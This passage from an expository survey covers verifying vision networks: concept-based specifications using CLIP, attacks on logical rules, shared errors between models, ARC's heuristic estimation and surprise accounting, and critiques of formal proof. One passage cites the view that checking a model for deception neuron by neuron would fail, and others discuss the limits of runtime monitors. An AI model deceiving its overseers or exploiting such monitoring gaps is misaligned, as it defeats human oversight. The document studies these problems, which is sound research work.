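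These networks were also tiny. For the traffic signs, f had 36 hidden neurons and g had 15. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that methods of this kind cannot scale to large networks and inputs. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) presents a related method that soundly proves implications between two classifiers on datasets that include CIFAR-10 and medical data. Each proof applies within a given region, such as the surroundings of one image, so the guarantees are typically as local as those of local robustness.

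### A reader attached to a hidden layer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided most of this difficulty. They studied a network from Audi that computes, from camera images, the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

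"Steering far to the left" is a simple condition on the network's outputs, but "the road bends to the right" has no definition in pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore use images labelled by people to train a small network h, the *input property characterizer*, to recognise the bend. The input to h is the list n of neuron outputs at a layer near the end of the Audi network.

The verifier then searches for a list n for which h outputs "yes" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output. If none exists, no image can cause this combination, because every image produces some list n, so the verifier can ignore the earlier layers. This is the proof by parts from the first view, and h supplies the condition that was missing for trucks.

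But many lists of numbers satisfy h even though no road scene would produce them, and these can make the proof fail. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the search to the range each neuron's output covered in the training data, for example −0.1 to 0.6. The proof then holds only within those ranges, so a monitor in the car has to check each new image and raise a warning if a neuron leaves its range.

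Even these ranges can be too loose, because they don't capture how neurons vary together. So in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved, on this condition, that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in a bend, and they suspected a flaw in the network itself.

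All of this assumes that h is perfect. To deal with an imperfect h, they divide the images into four groups, with these probabilities:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs "yes" | α | β |
| h outputs "no" | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the top row. It does not need to cover the β images, but including them does not make it unsound. The proof does not apply to the γ images, which are bends that h misses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images that h misses.

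This number can mislead when the dangerous situation is rare. Suppose 2% of images show a right bend and h always outputs "no". Then γ is 2%, and the formula gives a 98% guarantee, even though the proof is vacuous and covers no bends. The share of bends that h misses, γ / (α + γ), is more useful, and here it is 100%.

For some properties, such as whether there are vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, the characterizers did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that layers near the output tend to discard information that the output does not depend on. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a network that wrongly ignores a truck in the next lane may keep no information about it for h to detect. A separate network that starts from the pixels does not have this problem.

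### Specifications written in words

A characterizer needs labelled images for every new property. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, get the concepts from captions instead. In their specification language, the basic statement about an image is a *strength predicate*, such as

wheels > ears

which means that the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than "ears". Another basic statement, predict(truck), means that the classifier gives the label "truck". Engineers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". They can also write hasCon(wheels), which means that "wheels" is stronger than every other concept on a chosen list, usually one of concepts that are irrelevant to the image. Two examples are:

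- predict(truck) → wheels > ears
- hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) and not hasCon(ears) → predict(truck) or predict(car)

The first checks whether the classifier answers "truck" for sensible reasons, and the second restricts its answer when certain concepts are present. Neither is true or false without a *concept map*, a function that gives the strength of each concept in each image. Mangal and colleagues build theirs from CLIP.

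CLIP converts images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, called *embeddings*. Its training makes the embedding of an image point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its caption. The usual measure of this is the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. To find the direction for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues give CLIP dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average their embeddings. Nobody has to label any images.

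One could now compare each image's CLIP embedding with these directions. But a verifier would then have to process CLIP's image encoder, which is a large transformer, as well as the classifier. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the classifier into an encoder E, which turns an image into an embedding w, and a head, which turns w into scores. They then learn a table of numbers M and a list d so that, over the training images, Mw + d is as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. This is an *affine map*. With it, the strength of "wheels" in an image x is

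cos(M·E(x) + d, q_wheels)

where q_wheels is the direction for "wheels".

Their main theorem is that the classifier satisfies a specification on a set of images B exactly when its head satisfies the specification on the embeddings of those images. This holds because the label and the concept strengths depend on x only through E(x), so any statement built from them does too. The verifier needs neither the classifier's encoder nor CLIP's, although someone still has to describe the set of embeddings.

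This saving has a drawback for the third view, because CLIP does not process any image during the proof. CLIP supplied the concept directions and the examples for learning the map, but the concept strengths are computed from the classifier's own embedding. The concept map is therefore closer to the characterizer of Cheng and colleagues than to an independent detector.

### "Predicts truck" implies "wheels over ears"

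To prove this specification, a solver searches for a counterexample, an embedding w that meets four conditions:

- each number wᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ;
- the score for "truck" is at least as high as the score for every other label;
- z = Mw + d;
- z·q_ears > z·q_wheels, with both directions scaled to length 1.

Computing the cosine requires dividing by the length of z, which is not a linear operation, but both sides of the last condition are divided by the same length, so it cancels out. The head in the case study is a single linear layer, so all the conditions are linear, and the solver needed at most a few seconds. To measure how badly a specification fails, Mangal and colleagues add a number ε to the right-hand side of the last condition and look for the largest ε that still has a solution.

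The result depends heavily on the limits in the first condition. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the map leaves them unchanged, and w₁ is the strength of "wheels" and w₂ that of "ears". (With only two concepts, comparing their cosines gives the same order.) The score for "truck" is w₁ + 0.5 and the score for "dog" is w₂. Two photographs of trucks have the embeddings (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), so "wheels" exceeds "ears" by 0.2 in both. The smallest box containing both embeddings also contains (0.3, 0.7). The label at that point is still "truck", because the truck score is 0.8 and the dog score is 0.7, but "ears" exceeds "wheels" by 0.4. The specification therefore fails for the box even though it holds for both photographs.

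A box that bounds 512 numbers has 2^512 corners (a 155-digit number), and a training set of 21,000 images provides very little information about most of them.

### The RIVAL-10 case study

RIVAL-10 contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. People have marked which of 18 attributes, such as "wheels" or "wings", each photograph shows. Mangal and colleagues count an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of its training photographs show it. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 strength predicates, and all ten classes together give 522.

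The classifier, a ResNet18, labels 96.73% of the test images correctly. CLIP reaches 98.79% when it picks the class whose captions best fit the image. The affine map has an R² of 0.786 on the test data, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

To check the concept map, Mangal and colleagues measured how often photographs of each class satisfied that class's predicates. The rates for trucks and cars were consistently high, except for predicates involving "text". This held both for CLIP alone and for the version with the affine map.

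They then tried to prove the specifications that held for over 95% of the training images. As limits, they first used the smallest box around all the embeddings that the classifier labels "truck", then the smallest box around only the correctly labelled ones. The violations were smaller in the second box for every specification. Finally, they used layer rules, as in the first view, to sort the embeddings into groups, and put a smaller box around each group. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. The violations were smaller overall, and different specifications held in different boxes.

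Every specification held in three of these boxes, but each of the three contained only one embedding, so each proof covered a single point and amounted to a test. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

They also applied the method to CLIP itself, with boxes around the average embedding of each class, and found counterexamples in all cases, even when each of an embedding's 512 numbers could deviate from its average by only a quarter of a standard deviation. It is hard to know what this means for real images. If the numbers varied independently and followed bell curves, only a fifth of images would meet any one of these limits, and practically none would meet all 512. Even limits of two standard deviations would admit only about one image in 20 billion. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, so the true shares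 are higher, but such a box could easily be full of counterexamples and contain hardly any photographs.

A proof of "predicts truck implies wheels over ears" would not settle the claim about objects, even if it covered every photograph, because it concerns only images that the classifier labels "truck", and the danger is a truck labelled "car". The specifications for cars would help only a little. The relevant attributes for cars (wheels, metallic and rectangular) are also relevant for trucks, and 36 of the 45 predicates for cars are also predicates for trucks. Only the other nine, such as wheels > tall, could reveal a truck that the classifier has labelled "car".

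A better specification would start from the concepts, for example "if the image has wheels and is tall, the label is not 'car'". The language allows such specifications, and Mangal and colleagues tried some, but they published results only for the other kind.

### Using concepts to find faults

Concepts may be more useful for debugging than for proof. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined the 163 test images that the same ResNet18 mislabels. CLIP labels 145 of them correctly. For each of these 145, they converted the classifier's embedding with the affine map and applied CLIP's labeling method to the result. They attributed the error to the classifier's encoder if this label was wrong and to its head if the label was right. They found 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

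They tested the method by deliberately damaging the classifier. When they scrambled a few neurons throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But the method can point to the wrong part of the network when the damage is confined to a small area. When they damaged only one block of layers in the encoder, it attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. *CAFD* (2026) also maps a network's internal numbers into CLIP's space to look for faults by testing.

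Hu and colleagues also propose detecting mistakes while the classifier is running, by checking whether an image's strength predicates look more like those of past correct answers or past mistakes. Their introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but in the detailed results the method caught only 16.3% of misclassifications overall, while leaving 95.1% of correct answers unflagged. The rates for the ten classes range from 50% to 100%, which cannot average out to 16.3%, so the figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

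A strength predicate also does not establish that the classifier uses a concept. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by erasing concepts from the embedding and rerunning the head. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the label, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some correctly labelled ships, the background concept "harbour" was enough on its own, and for some correctly labelled deer, "forest" was.

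With n concepts, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to erase. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the label away from the original one. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so their explanations are less certain than a reader might expect from the word "formal".

### Attacks on rules

If proofs succeed only in small regions, one can search for violations instead. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes this for rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The method attaches a linear reader for each concept to a hidden layer of the classifier. It then changes the image's pixels until the rule fails, meaning the readers detect "red" and "octagonal" but the classifier does not output "stop sign". An ordinary adversarial attack aims only to change the label.

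The attack can also find problems that don't change the label. For the rule "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", it may find an image that the classifier still labels "stop sign" although the reader no longer detects an octagon. Someone must then decide whether the classifier or the reader has failed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that break the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" are a subset of the outputs that count as a successful ordinary attack. This follows directly, because breaking the rule requires two detected concepts as well as a wrong label. They hoped that searching for a smaller set of outputs would be more efficient, but outputs in a smaller set can also be harder to find. In a later paper with the same main title, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attacked a small network on MNIST. The ordinary attack caused a wrong label in 90%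 of cases and the attack on rules did so in 40%, though a wrong label is not the only way to break a rule.

Their most interesting experiment concerns shortcuts. They pasted a small rectangle into each traffic-sign image, a different colour for each class, so a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. They then retrained the networks on a mixture of normal and attacked images. The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) on the original images.

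| Network | No retraining | Retrained on ordinary attacks | Retrained on attacks on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Dankworth and colleagues seem to overstate the improvement over ordinary attacks when they call it significant for most of the networks. Nearly all of the gain comes from retraining on attacked images of either kind, and the extra gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the vision transformer. But that transformer did much worse against ordinary attacks after retraining on rules, scoring 0.676 compared with 0.885.

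They also warn that a network can satisfy a rule trivially if the readers never detect the concepts in it, the same failure that Xie and colleagues suspected in their proofs. The rules can also be wrong. The published list for MNIST includes the rules that an eight has a crossing and that a crossing means a four or a seven, so no eight can satisfy both. The list may mix alternatives for different handwriting styles, but even a digit is evidently hard to describe in a few rules.

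### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a verifier proves, for every possible image, that if g detects a truck, f does not answer "car". Then f can label a truck "car" only if g misses that truck, and therefore

share of trucks that f labels "car" ≤ share of trucks that g misses

If the proof covers only a limited region, one also has to add the share of trucks outside it. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only with respect to the concept map. The guarantee about trucks is never better than the measured quality of the second model.

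The inequality matters more because f and g tend to fail on the same images. CLIP mislabels 1.21% of the RIVAL-10 test images. If its errors were independent of ResNet18's, it would mislabel about 2 of the 163 images that ResNet18 gets wrong. By Hu and colleagues' numbers, it mislabels 18. Of the 28 trucks that ResNet18 mislabels, CLIP mislabels 6.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. CLIP and ResNet18 already differ in both respects, yet their errors coincide nine times as often as they would by chance. Part of the reason may be that some photographs are hard to recognise or have doubtful labels. But in a safety case, the guarantee matters most for those photographs.

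The overlap is worse when the second model depends on the classifier's own embedding. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 labels "ship". CLIP labels the photograph correctly, but it also outputs "ship" when given ResNet18's embedding through the affine map. In all 61 encoder errors, CLIP labeled the photograph correctly but the mapped embedding gave a wrong label.

Deliberate attacks can exploit this. Hu and colleagues changed test images by up to 8 steps per pixel value, which reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Most of the predicates expected of trucks were true for the altered images that it mislabelled "truck". An altered image of a dog could therefore satisfy "predicts truck implies wheels over ears", because the attack had changed both the label and the concept strengths.

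CLIP also has weaknesses. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP detects parts of objects or only infers them from the kind of object. It compares images of a class that show a certain part, images of the same class that do not, and images of a different class. On a collection of bird photographs, the average CLIP scores for the part were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73 respectively, so within a class the score was no higher when the part was visible. Across three datasets, the same-class images without the part got the higher average in 40% to 50% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

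If CLIP behaves the same way with trucks, the strength of "wheels" mainly reflects how much the image looks like a vehicle. Proving that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the model predicts "truck" would then establish little more than that images labelled "truck" look more like vehicles than animals.

### Validating the second model separately

Defenders reasonably reply that people can test the second model without relying on the network under test. Detecting trucks is a narrow task, and engineers can check g's output against the label on each photograph. They can also choose difficult photographs and reuse a well-tested g for every new version of f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a reference.

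The proof rules out every image that g recognises as a truck and f labels "car", including images that an attacker has altered. To make f call a truck a car, an attacker would have to fool g as well. Engineers could instead test f on the same photographs, an objection also raised about the digit patterns, but those tests would not cover other images.

A harder objection comes from Xie and colleagues' own argument that a formula for stop signs would make the network unnecessary. By the same reasoning, if g is reliable enough to define "truck", the car could use g itself. Sometimes this is impractical because the network f has to steer, which g cannot do, or because g is too slow. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too heavy to run alongside the classifier. But a model that is too heavy to run in a car is also far too large for today's verifiers. The largest specification network in Xie and colleagues'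 experiments had only 105 hidden neurons. A detector for a single class might be small enough to verify and still reliable, though nobody has yet shown this for photographs of trucks.

The validation also has to test whether the concept map detects concepts rather than classes. Mangal and colleagues checked whether photographs of trucks satisfy wheels > ears, but a concept map that only recognises trucks would pass. Since RIVAL-10 records the attributes of each photograph, a stricter test could compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels. Dankworth and colleagues separated concepts from classes by generating 7,227 pictures of signs with unrelated shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, so that a reader for "octagonal" cannot succeed by recognising the word "STOP".

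Conditions on the road matter too. CLIP labels nearly 99% of the RIVAL-10 test images correctly, but Hu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of only 14.8% when the brightness changes. Validating the model without varying the lighting would have missed this.

Finally, the number of photographs limits what any validation can establish. The RIVAL-10 test set contains 502 trucks. Even if a detector found all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one truck in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 photographs of trucks with no misses, taken in the conditions in which the car will drive. The expense of collecting them is a reason to let one regulator validate a detector for many manufacturers, but all their proofs would then share the same gaps.

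## Fourth view: tests and estimates should replace proof

In the first and third views, the guarantee about objects is no better than a measurement, either of how many images follow a pattern or of how many trucks a second model misses. Supporters of the fourth view want to improve the measurement and drop the proof. Some compute estimates from the network's weights, while others look for better tests and use neuron firing to decide what to test next.

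The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to predict and prevent dangerous behaviour in advanced AI systems, has taken the first idea furthest. It supported the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024).

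### The neuron that might cancel a curve

Many vision networks contain neurons that respond to curved edges. ARC's example has an "early curve detector" in one layer and a "late curve detector" in a later one. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects them, so the late neuron receives the early neuron's output from 25 neighbouring positions in the image. Someone who studies these weights may well conclude that the late detector fires because the early one does.

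Turning this into a connection fact, such as "whenever the early detector fires along a curve, the late detector fires", takes much more than the 25 weights, because the late neuron has other inputs. One of them could be an "anti-early curve detector", which fires for the same curves but has a negative weight. A proof has to show that no such neuron exists and that no group of neurons has the same combined effect.

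The Alignment Research Center sees this as a case of a general problem, that the absence of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise. A proof about a network must allow for the worst case of every possible interaction between its parts, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and each one loosens the bound.

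ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, a best guess based on the default assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, the best guess is that one digit in ten is a zero. For the curve detectors, the default assumption is that there is no anti-curve detector. The conclusion is *defeasible*, meaning it can change when someone points out more structure.

This assumption makes a large difference in the earlier example of a neuron whose 249 small inputs could together cancel an output of 1. Suppose that only 125 of those inputs have a weight of −0.01 and the other 124 have a weight of 0.01. In the worst case they still subtract 1.25, so there is no proof. But if the inputs vary independently and evenly over their range, their total contribution averages −0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.046. It would have to fall more than twenty standard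 deviations below its average to cancel the early detector. We can therefore estimate heuristically that the late detector practically always fires.

The estimate assumes that the inputs are independent. But training might have tuned the 125 negative inputs to the same curves as the early detector, and the 124 positive ones to something else. The late detector would then not fire on those curves, and the estimate would be wrong in every case that mattered. The calculation would not reveal the error. A proof attempt would have failed whether or not the inputs were independent, which makes it less useful than the estimate when they are but much safer when they aren't.

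ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for Gross and colleagues' small transformer, which finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows one of their proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

### Counting surprise

If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, one needs some other way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The rule is

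total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A good explanation makes the sum of two parts small. The first part counts the things in the explanation that work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit passes all eight inputs through a tree of seven gates, and one last gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

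There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each original input enters one half through a NOT gate and the other half without one. At every later point, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. Checking this for 15 pairs of connections takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that matching points in the two halves tend to have opposite values. If the AND and OR gates are assumed to be random, the correlation between matching points shrinks by half with each layer, from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the last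 gate. The chance of TRUE therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half. In a smaller version, the top half would compute "x and y" and the bottom half "not x or not y". One of these is always true, so their OR is always true and no surprise remains.

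| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The last gate, the NOT gates, and the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the complete explanation is a proof, but surprise accounting also gives credit to the two partial ones. It also suggests when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. ARC chose the top half of this circuit at random and then copied and negated it, so there was no further structure to find.

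The third row of the table is a little worrying, though. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates is an essential step towards the full explanation, but by itself it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce total surprise. Such a search could easily miss a step that barely reduces surprise until the next step is taken.

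### Estimates that compete with sampling

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a more concrete target. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that one can always do at least as well by analysing the network. If M(x) is the output for a random input x, and G is the estimate, the condition is

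(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

where E is the average and Var the variance over all inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from 1/ε² random samples, and the estimator may take about as long as running those samples would. It also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of weights. As stated, this has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer. The final version therefore asks for estimates that are accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

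The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has not formally defined this, but the idea is that an estimate should follow from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 true-or-false inputs and always outputs 1, while the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. Sampling and a mechanistic estimator each run the network on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, which is correct. The mechanistic estimator gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the explanation provides no structural reason to expect the same output on the other million or so inputs.

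This would be perverse for an engineer with a working test set. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that if the network always outputs 1, there must be a short explanation of why, and an estimator that had the explanation would get the right answer. ARC hopes this approach will let it estimate probabilities that are far too small to measure. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probabilities of the three events separately would take about three million.

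So far, the principle has worked best for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and compute the distribution of each layer's outputs from the previous layer's. They describe each distribution by its *cumulants*, which include each neuron's average output and how groups of neurons vary together, from pairs up to a chosen size K.

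The small network from the first section shows how this works and how it can fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. The weighted input of A is x₁ − x₂, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, so the average output of A is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The same is true of B. The weighted input of C therefore averages 0.5 × 0.564 − 0.2 × 0.564 = 0.169, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If this input also followed a bell curve, C would fire for 65% of inputs, but it actually fires for 44%. The bell curve fits poorly because A and B both output zero in a quarter of cases, which makes the weighted input of C exactly zero. A hundred random samples would typically have given an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true figure.

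In a wide network, each weighted input is the sum of hundreds of terms, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has made little effort to optimise the code.

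The results for rare events matter more for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Most sets of 5,695 samples would not contain the event.

ARC has opened the problem to others with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for better estimators (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The challenge starts with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers.

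### Trained networks are much harder

A network that recognises trucks has trained weights rather than random ones. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular combinations of many neurons important, and a method that tracks only small groups of neurons will miss them. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, but it does not yet have a method for this.

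*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks, shows how early this work is. It dates from January 2026 and comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The networks ARC has studied longest are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes sequences of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It divides the inputs into a few wedges, and in each wedge the difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, and the mismatch produces an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for the first four wedges, and 22 bits for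 the near-equality in the other two. This total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

ARC also more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters. The one after that has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, handles sequences of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. One of its neurons outputs approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Another outputs approximately the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. The researchers could explain five neurons in this way, and they used the idea to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99%. But they could not turn these explanations into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and small errors in the five descriptions add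 up. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reason from neurons to behaviour, with or without proofs. Even the two tiny vision transformers in the verification competition have more than 150 times as many parameters. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that checking a model for deception one neuron at a time would fail, because deception lies in how the components interact. The researcher also writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and that it has spent very little time on real-world inputs. An estimate about photographs of trucks would have to handle such inputs.

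The programme had another setback in December 2026. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so its sum over all N grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better and keep this sum finite. Such estimators exist for several random problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. For that problem, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) had already presented estimators competitive with sampling. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which they then verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

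The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small piece of evidence against ARC's wider programme. They had hoped that "strictly better than sampling" could serve as a formal substitute for "mechanistic", but this now looks unlikely. So there is still no formal test that separates a trustworthy heuristic estimate from a lucky one. A proof doesn't have this problem, since a small program can check each step.

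In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Is formal verification overrated?

ARC objects to how much work proofs about networks take. Other critics doubt that proofs about AI would mean much even if they were easy to produce. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program that is supposed to meet it, and reality. A proof connects the program to the specification, but not to the properties people want or to reality. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs that violate a property the programmer has written down, without needing a full specification.

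Hatfield-Dodds argues that verification tools are far from being able to usefully handle even a model with a few billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof is irrelevant to the real model if it treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. The competition results given earlier mostly support both points.

The other part would remain even with perfect tools. Some researchers propose to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, a formal description of the system's surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, propose requiring machines that synthesise DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.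 Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules that such proofs would need.

Omohundro answers that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. An untrusted AI could deliver each design with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design. He also expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce very soon. That expectation has held up well. AI models have since settled many conjectures, including ARC's.

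The reply is strong where people can write the specification. For example, a program can come with a proof that it never leaks a secret key or never runs two motors against each other. The reply is weaker for vision, partly because a better theorem prover doesn't supply a definition of a truck. The networks that Kaulen trained to be easy to certify were also designed for verification in this sense, and they lost a lot of ordinary accuracy as a result.

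Design might help more if it made the system less dependent on the camera. An engineer could add a simple controller that brakes whenever a distance sensor reports an obstacle, and prove that the controller works whatever the vision network outputs. The sensor could still fail, but "closer than 20 metres" is a specification, unlike "a truck". Hatfield-Dodds regards formal verification as one useful method among several.

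### Tests that count firing neurons

If proof is out of reach, one can at least choose tests carefully. In conventional software, testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed. This is useless for a neural network, because a single image executes practically all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore*. They measure *neuron coverage*:

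neuron coverage = neurons that fire for at least one test / all neurons

The reasoning is that a neuron that never fires in testing may take part in behaviour that nobody has examined. (The threshold for "firing" can vary, but zero is the simplest choice.)

DeepXplore changes images step by step to make both new neurons fire and several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new images. The tool found thousands of errors, including steering decisions that would have sent a car into a guard rail. But it reports nothing when all the networks make the same mistake, as CLIP and ResNet18 often did.

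Full neuron coverage can also be easy to reach. In the small network, the input (1, 0) makes A, B and C fire, and (0, 1) makes B and D fire, so these two tests achieve 100% coverage. But neither test disproves the false conjecture that C fires whenever A fires.

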